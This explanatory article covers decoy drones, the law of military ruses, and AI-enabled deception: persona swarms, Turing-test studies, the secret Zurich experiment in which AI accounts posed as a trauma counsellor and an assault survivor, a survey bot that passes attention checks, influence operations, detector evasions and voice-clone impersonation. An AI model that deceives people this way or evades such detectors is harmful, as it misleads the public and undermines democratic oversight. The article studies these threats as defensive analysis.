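Since September 2025, Ukrainian official sources have published roughly how many of the drones launched are attack drones. The most detailed analysis, in Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), treats the rest as decoys. The calculation below does the same with the April figures from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). For May, Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gives an estimate by Clément Molin, an open-source analyst.

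| Period | Decoys as a share of drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | about 41% | Anokhin, from official counts |
| April 2026 | about 34% | Institute for Science and International Security, from official counts |
| May 2026 | 30–40% | Molin, in Militarnyi |
| Mid-2026, large attacks only | 35–40% | Frontliner |
| Planned production for 2026 | about 45% | Frontliner |

Anokhin also gives 41 percent for the whole of 2025, but the figures for January to August use the same fixed share for every month, so they don't measure how many decoys were launched then. The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because most of them probably come from the same Ukrainian counts. The proportion also varies from night to night. About 300 of the 653 drones launched on 5 to 6 December 2025 were attack drones, while in small, targeted raids attack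 drones can make up as much as 80 percent.

Counting decoys makes the defence look more effective. In December 2025, 886 of 5,131 drones hit something, so Ukraine appears to have stopped 83 percent. If all the hits came from the 3,065 attack drones, it stopped 71 percent of those. Anokhin's hits and interceptions add up exactly to the launches, so a decoy that crashed by itself presumably counts as an interception.

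Frontliner reports that Ukrainian air defences cannot distinguish attack drones from decoys. Even defenders who could often tell them apart would still have to shoot at suspected decoys. Suppose, with invented figures, that an interceptor costs $20,000 and always hits, and that an armed drone that gets through does $1 million of damage. Shooting is then worthwhile if the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 2 percent. If 60 percent of drones are armed, a defender should hold fire only on evidence more than 70 times as likely to come from a decoy as from an armed drone, and a blurry radar track or an odd engine note is much weaker evidence than that.

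The calculation changes when the interceptor is expensive or scarce. General Bryan Fenton, then head of US Special Operations Command, told Congress that American forces were shooting down $10,000 drones with $2 million missiles, CEPA reports. At that price, on the same invented figures, it would make sense to let even a drone known to be armed go by, unless it was heading for something especially valuable. Shooting also reveals where the defences are. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, told CEPA that Russia uses decoys to find air defence units and then avoids them or hits them with later strikes. Some Gerberas carry cameras to watch how Ukrainian interceptors work.

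Defenders cannot safely assume that a decoy is harmless. Ihnat warned in October 2025 that Gerberas can carry explosives, according to Ukrainform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The Gerbera-2 followed a year later. Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, cites an analysis by Ukrainian military intelligence that describes it as an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. Crews that had learned to recognise a Gerbera and leave it until last now have to reconsider. Russia also puts dummy missiles on some Shaheds, after fitting real air-to-air missiles to others, so that defenders will send several units after what seems a priority target, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*.

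It is hard to say how much the decoys help Russia. Anokhin finds the lowest hit rates in the mass attacks, where decoys are most common; on 26 to 27 December only 25 of 519 drones hit anything. Decoys may still help in these attacks, which usually include missiles, because a drone that absorbs an interceptor may let a missile through. The drone statistics do not count this. Raids near the front are also easier to carry out than raids deep in Ukraine, which may explain part of the difference in hit rates. Ukrainian commanders evidently think decoys are worth having, because they use them too. One told CEPA that his unit launches decoys to open a corridor across the front line, where Russian air defence is densest. Some decoys cost a few thousand dollars, against about $200,000 for a long-range attack drone.

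### Where decoys fail

A perfect decoy would cost nearly as much as the thing it imitates, and a convincing fake command post takes radios, vehicles and soldiers that the unit needs elsewhere. The War Room article argues that military planners worry about this too much, because a decoy only has to complicate a decision for a short time. In its examples from the Gulf and the Balkans in the 1990s, Western pilots bombed boards and bed sheets arranged to look like tanks, and missed real tanks beside burning tyres.

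Those pilots had little time to look, but drones that loiter for hours give an observer time to notice that no supplies arrive. A cheap dummy may fool a drone that passes once, while a site under constant watch needs a crew.

An attacker can also inspect the target after the strike. A Modern War Institute article opens with a scene in which Russian bloggers study a video of a destroyed radar and notice an unusual generator, interceptors apparently made of wood, and a man calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck. By then the decoy has served its purpose, since the real unit has fired or moved. But analysts can look for the same generator next time, so that model of decoy may not work for long.

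Automated target recognition could speed up that learning. Software can compare a suspected gun with thousands of images, check whether its heat fits its shape, and search for it in older pictures. Bendett thinks AI could also separate decoy drones from armed ones by size, motor sound and flight path. The Snake Island Institute judged in September 2025 that fully automatic recognition of ground decoys was not yet possible and that human operators remained decisive. The technology has no doubt improved since, but poor video still limits what better software can detect. It may be more useful for quickly combining data from several sensors, which would force the deceiver to fake consistent signals for all of them.

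### What the law allows

Nearly all of this deception is lawful. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, permits ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. But the treaty also requires each side to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control, and a dummy launcher placed beside an apartment block could draw a missile strike that endangers the people living there.

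Article 37 of the treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to be a civilian, to surrender or to be incapacitated by wounds. A separate rule forbids misuse of the red cross, so an army may not paint one on its command post even if nobody dies.

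Simulated people and voices can be lawful ruses or perfidy, depending on what they lead the enemy to believe. Heated mannequins in a trench, or loudspeakers that play the noise of a battalion, are ruses, because the enemy owes no protection to soldiers who are ready to fight. The US Army's 1956 manual, *The Law of Land Warfare*, listed orders falsely attributed to the enemy's commander among legitimate ruses, which suggests that using a voice clone to give such orders could also be lawful. Using a synthetic voice to offer surrender over the radio so that a hidden gunner can shoot whoever comes to accept it is perfidy, just as it would be with a human voice. So is playing recorded cries of a wounded man to lure soldiers out to help.

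The law is less clear when a trick only protects the side using it. For example, an army might play recordings of children at an ammunition depot so that the enemy holds its fire. The recording itself does not kill or capture anyone, so Article 37 may not cover it, though other rules might apply. Soldiers who discovered the trick would have reason to doubt the next children they heard, even if those children were real.

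## Can the public still tell a crowd from a set of automated accounts?

Someone reading two hundred angry replies under a news story cannot go and look at the people who wrote them, whereas a drone crew can fly back to inspect a Patriot launcher it suspects is a decoy. For years this mattered less because most fake crowds online were badly made.

### From copied posts to swarms

Operators of older botnets, sets of bots under one controller, relied on repetition. They had hundreds of accounts post the same message, hoping that a platform's ranking software would treat the topic as popular. Investigators could spot these fake crowds by looking for accounts that posted the same text or link, or that repeatedly posted within minutes of each other, without deciding whether any single post was fake.

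*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes how malicious swarms of AI agents might work. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, and vary their tone and content while working towards a shared goal. They adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One account might complain about its landlord in March, mention its new flat in May and argue back when someone challenges it. A single operator could set the general line for thousands of these accounts and let each improvise, so there would be no script for investigators to find.

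A swarm can also fake disagreement. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-affiliated communications centre in Riga, lists roles that a small cluster of personas might play, including a concerned insider, a worried parent and a sceptic whose "fair questions" the others answer. Readers who take an argument as a sign of real debate could be misled.

### Why numbers persuade

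Schroeder and colleagues think the main danger is "synthetic consensus", in which one operator's accounts look like many people who independently reached the same view. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes it as the illusion that "everyone is saying this", which can shift beliefs even when people dispute the individual claims.

Following a crowd is often sensible, provided its members judged for themselves. Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a new bridge, and each is typically wrong by £20 million, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, most cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only about £2 million. Suppose one operator then adds 50 accounts that all guess £20 million too high. The average of the 150 guesses will be nearly £7 million too high, and a reader who thinks 150 people were consulted will trust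 it more than before. The error can outlast the fake accounts, because real people who believe the figure will repeat it.

Whether fake crowds change many minds is much less certain. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its human staff could write and test only a limited amount of content. The staff's limits are a reason to expect AI to do better, but they don't show that it has.

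### Can people recognise a machine by talking to it?

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Across 1,023 games with 284 participants, judges chose the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers instructed it to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36 percent of the time without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, so they were not just guessing.

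Most judges made small talk. The few who said something bizarre or tried to trick the program with lines such as "ignore all previous instructions" were right more often.

That test lasted only five minutes, and its participants were American. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has much less text to train on, and gave judges no time limit. In May 2026, 36 judges put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2. Seventeen correctly identified which was which, 16 got it wrong and three were undecided. Judges relied heavily on language, especially colloquial Finnish, which misled them because the model wrote it convincingly. Questions about the known habits and limits of AI models worked better. With so few judges, the test cannot exclude some modest skill among Finns, but the results show that it is not one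 a person could depend on.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) reported a contrary result. They followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so their result is weak evidence about current models.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. This was closer to ordinary life than a Turing test, in which judges know that one of their two partners is a machine. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, software drafted 16 replies to each post and a language model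 picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the team analysed the 478 that their posters had not deleted. Personalised replies won a delta 18 percent of the time and replies without personal information 17 percent, against about 3 percent for human comments. The human figure includes hasty comments, so comparing the accounts with individual users is fairer. The personalised replies did better than 99 percent of those users. According to the researchers, nobody on the forum suggested that AI had written the comments, but nobody asked users about it, and some may have had unspoken doubts.

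Some of the accounts claimed experiences that no program can have, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university defended approving the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The university later said it would not publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, so other researchers may never be able to check these figures properly.

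### Polls, public comments and petitions

Officials can ignore comment threads more easily than polls, consultations and petitions, which governments use to find out what people want. All three can now include automated responses.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building a program that fills in online questionnaires. It takes on a persona with an age, income, education and home state, and remembers its earlier answers. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse like a person and types with plausible mistakes. The program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trick questions of the kind survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. When Westwood set it tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, it declined 97.7 percent of the time. Its knowledge of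 state capitals was a slight giveaway, since it knew 75 percent of them, more than most Americans would.

In a close race, a few fake answers can change which candidate leads a poll. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed who was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign.

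But the accounts first have to be chosen for the poll. If a company draws its 1,600 respondents at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker who wants 17 of them needs about 1,000 accounts on the panel, and has to keep them all looking genuine. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Reply to Westwood*, arguing that Westwood showed a program can complete a survey, which is much easier than going undetected for months on a panel that tracks devices and past behaviour. Westwood notes that open-enrolment surveys are most at risk, while those that contact people by random dialling or postal address are probably immune.

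Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person. At a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16 percent of 400. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older scripted bots, because chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test the tool. The detector caught all 125 chatbot-completed surveys in a trial, but those chatbots may not have been built to evade detection as well as Westwood's, and the study would not have counted responses from any that fooled the detector.

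A real person can also have an AI agent answer a survey for them. *Who Answered This Survey?* distinguishes this from inventing respondents, and notes that a check might catch the real person using an agent but miss the invented respondents. The same article cites a March 2026 poll, which may have the same problem, in which 80 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about bots answering surveys used for public decisions.

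Public comments are easier to fake than polls because nobody selects who takes part. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for millions, which used real people's names without their consent, and a college student had submitted millions more on the other side. Much of this was crude and repetitive. Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a state health insurance proposal and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half the total. People who later tried to pick them out did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew the comments.

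In theory, an American agency weighs the arguments in public comments rather than counting the commenters, so ten thousand copies of one letter should have about as much influence as a single letter. Ten thousand different letters are harder to handle because someone has to read them to find out whether they contain anything new. A petition, by contrast, is mainly a count. If clerks check the signatures against the electoral roll, it still shows roughly how many voters signed, but a petition that requires only an email address shows very little about how many people signed.

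### What recent campaigns achieved

Public evidence of AI-assisted influence campaigns comes largely from the companies whose tools the operators used. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans of various backgrounds and blamed data centres for high electricity bills, linking to real news stories. Its operators had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which recommended building trustworthy everyday personas, having accounts interact with each other and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook closed some. The other group criticised American tariffs, and one member called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. Most posts that OpenAI found got little or no engagement, and it put the activity in the lowest category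 of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

A Russian campaign took more trouble over its appearance, promoting the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Most posts had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of the scale's third category, for campaigns on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

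Fake accounts can also target moderators, who may remove a post or an account if enough users complain. According to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), Chinese operators ran thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. Such a campaign can succeed without persuading any readers, and it would not show up in engagement figures.

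None of these operations was a swarm in Schroeder and colleagues' sense, because people were still writing the prompts and running the accounts. Their low reach also partly reflects which campaigns get caught. OpenAI sees only its own customers, and its June report mentions that Chinese strategy favours open models that operators run themselves. OpenAI was also a target of one of the campaigns. Still, reports from 2024 fit the same pattern. According to Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that the operators had new technology but still had trouble getting anyone to believe their posts. Besides writing posts, operators have to attract real followers, which new accounts lack even when a thousand of them follow each other.

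Bots can also manipulate the measures. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to raise the view counts of AI-made clips before the US midterm elections, including ones in which Robert De Niro and Cher seem to attack Democrats. People take a high view count as a sign that others found a clip worth watching. Researchers also use view counts to estimate reach, so they may overestimate the influence of a clip that mostly bots watched.

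### Mistaking people for bots

Whenever a judge in Jones and Bergen's experiment picked the program as the human, they also mistook a real person for a machine. Judges made this mistake in nearly three out of four games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Survey researchers have also mistaken people for machines, on a larger scale. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes Litman, a researcher whose team traced answers that seemed to come from bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

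Some people also make the accusation in bad faith. Schroeder and colleagues warn that users can discredit someone by calling them a bot, and that some bot operators may welcome exposure because it spreads doubt. A minister who faces thousands of angry messages can say that they came from a bot farm. If voters sent them, the minister has dismissed good evidence of what voters think.

How often people are right when they accuse an account of being a bot depends on how many bots there are, and estimates differ widely. Twitter used to tell investors that fewer than 5 percent of its daily users were fake or spam accounts, while a 2017 academic estimate put bots at 9 to 15 percent of active accounts. The two figures cover different groups, since many harmless bots are neither fake nor spam. Platforms have reasons to give a low number, and academic detectors label some real people as bots.

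The chance that an accused account belongs to a real person depends heavily on how common bots are. If a detector catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people, then among 1,000 accounts of which 50 are bots, it flags 45 bots and about 48 people, so just over half of its accusations are wrong. If 150 of the accounts are bots, it flags 135 bots and about 43 people, and roughly a quarter are wrong. An ordinary user judging by writing style is far less accurate than this detector.

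### Looking for unlikely coordination

One way to find AI accounts is to examine what they write. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, replying in the same threads. Given one human post and one AI post, three standard detectors would rate the AI post as more suspicious only 65 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector trained on these imitations reached 97 percent, but only about 72 percent on individual posts by real Twitter bots. Averaging over 20 posts from each account raised this to about 97 percent. But those bots were easy cases because they had revealed in their own posts that they were bots, and they were built before AI writing was as good as it is now. The researchers say nobody should use their tool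 to ban accounts automatically.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag the many honest people who use AI to write, so investigators also look for accounts that resemble each other more than chance would explain. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this approach in *TeleTwin* by planting invented campaigns among 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four that pushed a made-up story.

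| What the detector looks for | When it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same words | An AI rewrite for each channel |
| The same link | Posts share a web address | Leaving out the link |
| Synchronised posting | Channels post within five minutes of each other | Spreading posts over six hours |
| Similar meaning | Channels push the story four times a day | Pushing a vague story once a day |

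The first three evasions take an operator with a language model almost no effort. The detector for similar meaning is harder to evade. It turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in Russian and the other in English. It then counts close matches between channels and adjusts for how much each channel publishes, because otherwise big news outlets that cover the same events would appear to be coordinating. It ranked the planted channels almost perfectly when they posted their story four times a day.

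The detector did much worse at one post a day. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, where each channel told the story in its own voice, the detector had to flag about 17 percent of real channels to catch 80 percent of the fake ones. In a set this size, that means flagging roughly 30 real channels for every eight fake ones. Posting slowly also has a drawback for the operator, because ten channels posting once a day do not look like much of a crowd. The operator can make up for this with more accounts, but then has to maintain them.

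*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends, memes and shared identity often lead real people to post in similar ways without planning to. The false alarms in the Telegram test therefore fell on some groups more than others. In the hardest case, the detector flagged about 30 percent of channels that offer alternative views of geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A simpler detector that compares wording had a different bias. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but a platform that acted on either detector would silence some political communities far more than others.

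Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote all the posts. Every detector failed there, because the simulated channels already resembled each other about 40 times more closely than real ones do. Real channels could also become more alike as more of their owners write with AI. When ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, some were persuaded and began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

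## What changes when an official's voice can be copied?

People who run fake accounts have to build a following before anyone listens to them. A minister or a general already has one, and some of the people who recognise that person's voice have a duty to obey the official. An impostor who can copy the voice may need to convince only one listener.

### Recordings and callers

With recent systems, a forger can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, and most officials have hours of it online. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how the software works. A speaker encoder reduces the speech sample to a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. An acoustic model, already trained on other people's speech, combines those numbers with a typed text and predicts how the sound would change from moment to moment if the speaker read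 the text aloud. A vocoder turns the prediction into audio.

The forger ends up with a recording, which cannot answer questions. One way around this is voice conversion, in which software changes the sound of a person's voice while keeping the words and intonation. If the software is fast enough, a human impostor can hold a conversation in the official's voice, and the listener will mistake one live speaker for another.

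An impersonator can also give the cloned voice to a voice agent. Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an automated scam caller from publicly available parts. A speech recogniser transcribes what the victim says, a language model composes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, describe newer systems that can listen while they speak, which helps them handle interruptions.

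Voice agents are still weak at responding to tone. Transcribing speech discards it, and Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) reports that live systems usually recognise distress when asked about it but otherwise respond to the words. In one demonstration, a crying caller to the emergency services insisted that everything was fine, and the system, GPT Realtime 2, ended the call.

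### What listeners accept and reject

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people in Britain a similar question about 40 human voices and their clones. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) had 1,290 listeners compare recordings of 100 American public figures with other genuine recordings, with clones, and with recordings of different people of the same gender and a similar age and accent.

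| Experiment | Question | "Yes" to genuine speech | "Yes" to a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Is it the same speaker? | 100% (median listener) | 83% (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh | Is it the same speaker? | 69% | 59% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Is the voice real? | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Is the voice human? | 62% | 58% |

Recognising a voice is therefore weak evidence that it isn't a clone. On Tang and Groh's figures, listeners accepted the genuine speaker 69 percent of the time and a clone 59 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If an officer thinks a voicemail is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, deciding that it sounds like the general raises the chance that it is genuine from 50 to only 54 percent. Recognition is better at ruling out an ordinary impostor. Listeners accepted a different real person 26 percent of the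 time, so if the alternative were an impostor instead of a clone, the chance would rise from 50 to 73 percent.

The two matching experiments got different results on how readily people accept genuine speech, probably because Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, while Barrington's speakers recorded theirs for a single project. An official sounds different when calling from a car than when giving a speech. Familiarity with the speaker should also help, and in 78 percent of Tang and Groh's judgments the listener could not name the speaker. A deputy who talks to a minister every day would probably do better than these listeners, though a foreign counterpart who has met the minister twice might not.

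Listeners also mistake real voices for fakes, and they do so more often when the fakes are convincing. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners called the real recordings human 81 percent of the time when the fakes alongside them were generic AI voices, which are easier to spot, and 62 percent of the time when the fakes were clones. A third group heard human, generic AI and cloned voices together and called the real recordings human 72 percent of the time and the clones 70 percent.

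Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found that listeners did even worse at judging the opening lines of scam calls, half read by people and half by generic AI voices. Their 22 listeners were right 37.5 percent of the time, and a majority labelled five of the eight human recordings as AI. But only two people read the human versions, from scripts with the hesitations written in, so the result may reflect those readings more than listeners' general ability. Practice may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

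Live conversations gave listeners more clues. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems and to each other, and collected 2,968 judgments of the recordings. Listeners judged the systems to be human 7 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real people speaking English and 70 percent for those speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated. The data end in September 2025, and newer systems have probably narrowed the gap.

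### Impostors in war and diplomacy

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a video on the website of the Ukrainian television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Viewers noticed that the head did not match the body and that the voice was too deep. Zelensky posted a denial within hours, and the Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it. The forgery was poor even for its time, so its failure is weak evidence of how soldiers would respond to a convincing one.

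In mid-June 2025, an impostor who copied the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, created an account on the messaging app Signal. The impostor privately contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two of them received voicemails. Voicemail suits a forger who has only a cloned voice, because the recipient can't interrupt with a question.

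US authorities suspected that the aim was to gain access to information or accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The account's display name looked like a State Department email address, but the address did not work. Nobody has said publicly whether that detail exposed the impostor. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had been unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. The authorities had not identified the culprit when the cable became public in July.

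The Rubio messages were part of a wider pattern. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior officials since April, using texts and AI-generated voice messages. They wanted to build rapport and then get into the targets' personal accounts, and many of the targets were current or former officials. The bureau advised people not to assume such messages were authentic. By December it had traced the activity back to 2023. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), once the impostors had someone's attention, they discussed current events, asked about US policy, proposed meetings with high-ranking officials, and requested personal documents or money transfers. The policy questions may be the most useful of these to a foreign intelligence service, because a target who answers one might never realise that anything was wrong.

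Scammers have since used the technique on less prominent people. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes scammers who copied one sheriff's voice, and *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning about this kind of fraud before the US midterm elections.

Publicly known military use has so far been mainly in training. The regiment that plays the enemy at the US Army's National Training Center clones visiting commanders' voices from online videos of speeches and ceremonies, then uses the clones to give the commanders' units fake orders. Its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, told Breaking Defense for *'California jammin'* (2026) that the regiment had "tested it successfully". The article does not report how many soldiers obeyed a false order or how others recognised one, and any harm was simulated.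 The example shows that an opposing force with ordinary resources can make the fakes, but it is weak evidence of how often they work.

These cases did little known damage, but known cases are a biased sample. A minister who confided in a fake Rubio might not have discovered the deception, or might have kept quiet about it. Fraud leaves clearer traces because money goes missing. Sun and colleagues cite a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to someone imitating its parent company's chief executive.

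Investigators can sometimes trace the people behind a cloned voice, even when the clone may deceive listeners. In January 2024 tens of thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the man who made the audio received $150. Investigators identified him, the political consultant who hired him and the telephone company that carried the calls. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million. All three were within reach of American authorities, but a foreign intelligence service would not be.

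### Calling a real recording fake

Good clones also help people who really did say something damaging, because they can claim the recording is fake. The benefit they hope to gain from this lie is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented responses from those politicians. Some responses falsely called the story misinformation, either stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more or blaming opponents to rally supporters.

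Both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. But they largely failed to raise support when participants had seen the scandal on video, and in another experiment a fact-check removed the gain. The false claims did not lower trust in the media generally.

These failures may not last, because the paper appeared in February 2024 and viewers who have since seen many convincing fakes may find it easier to believe that a video is one of them. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners became more doubtful of genuine speech after hearing good clones for only a few minutes. The 2024 paper's experiments compared text with video, so they don't show how people would treat a disputed sound recording, which has no picture to support it.

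A telephone call is also harder to fact-check than a speech that hundreds of people attended, because the call usually has only two witnesses, one of whom may be lying. A commander who seems to order an attack on civilians in a recording can now say that someone cloned the voice, and a court would then need the original file, the call records or the testimony of whoever received the order. Courts could never safely rely on a recording alone, since actors and editors could fake one, but claims of forgery used to sound far less likely.

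### Checking who is speaking

The checks that stop impersonation do not depend on how a voice sounds. The simplest is to hang up and call back on a number the listener already had. This works even against a perfect clone, because the new call does not go to the impostor. It fails if the impostor has taken over the real person's phone or account, or if that person does not pick up.

A code word works during the call if both people agreed on it beforehand and kept it secret. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a voice expert's advice that every family should have one. A question about something private can also work. According to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*, a Ferrari executive stopped an impostor in 2024 by asking about a book the real person had recommended. A voice agent can answer questions about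 anything its operator has found online, so the question has to be about something neither person has posted.

Written confirmation leaves a record and gives the recipient time to notice that a request is odd, but it has to arrive by a separate route. The Rubio impostor also sent a text message, which confirmed nothing because it came from the same false account.

Armies have long used codes to authenticate orders by radio, and encryption keeps most outsiders off their networks. But encryption doesn't show who is holding a radio, and an enemy may capture one that still works. If soldiers cannot rely on recognising the voice, they have to check the order, which takes time at every level of command. If each check takes three minutes, an order that passes from brigade to battalion to company to platoon arrives nine minutes late, which could be long enough for an artillery battery to move away.

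Jamming makes a cloned voice harder to check. US Army units plan four ways to communicate, each a backup for the one before, and Breaking Defense reports that the later ones may offer only a crackling radio or a slow text chat. Captain Jonathan Maher, a former officer in the opposing force, said that messages between headquarters then take longer, causing "a slower reaction that gives us a tactical advantage". An enemy could jam the main network, so that nobody can easily call back, and send a cloned voice over a backup. Even if nobody obeyed the voice, a few false orders could slow the whole brigade if they made it check its genuine ones.

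Commanders can limit the delay by checking only the orders that would do most damage if false, such as an order to cease fire or withdraw. These can also be the most urgent, so a unit under heavy fire may have to choose between acting on a doubtful voice and waiting. The opposing force avoids some of this problem by constantly sending information over all four networks, so a false order on one would probably conflict with the information on the others. It also trusts junior leaders to act without waiting for approval, and a troop commander who knows the plan may notice that an order makes no sense.

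## Can a cyberattack carried out by AI agents be traced to a person or a state?

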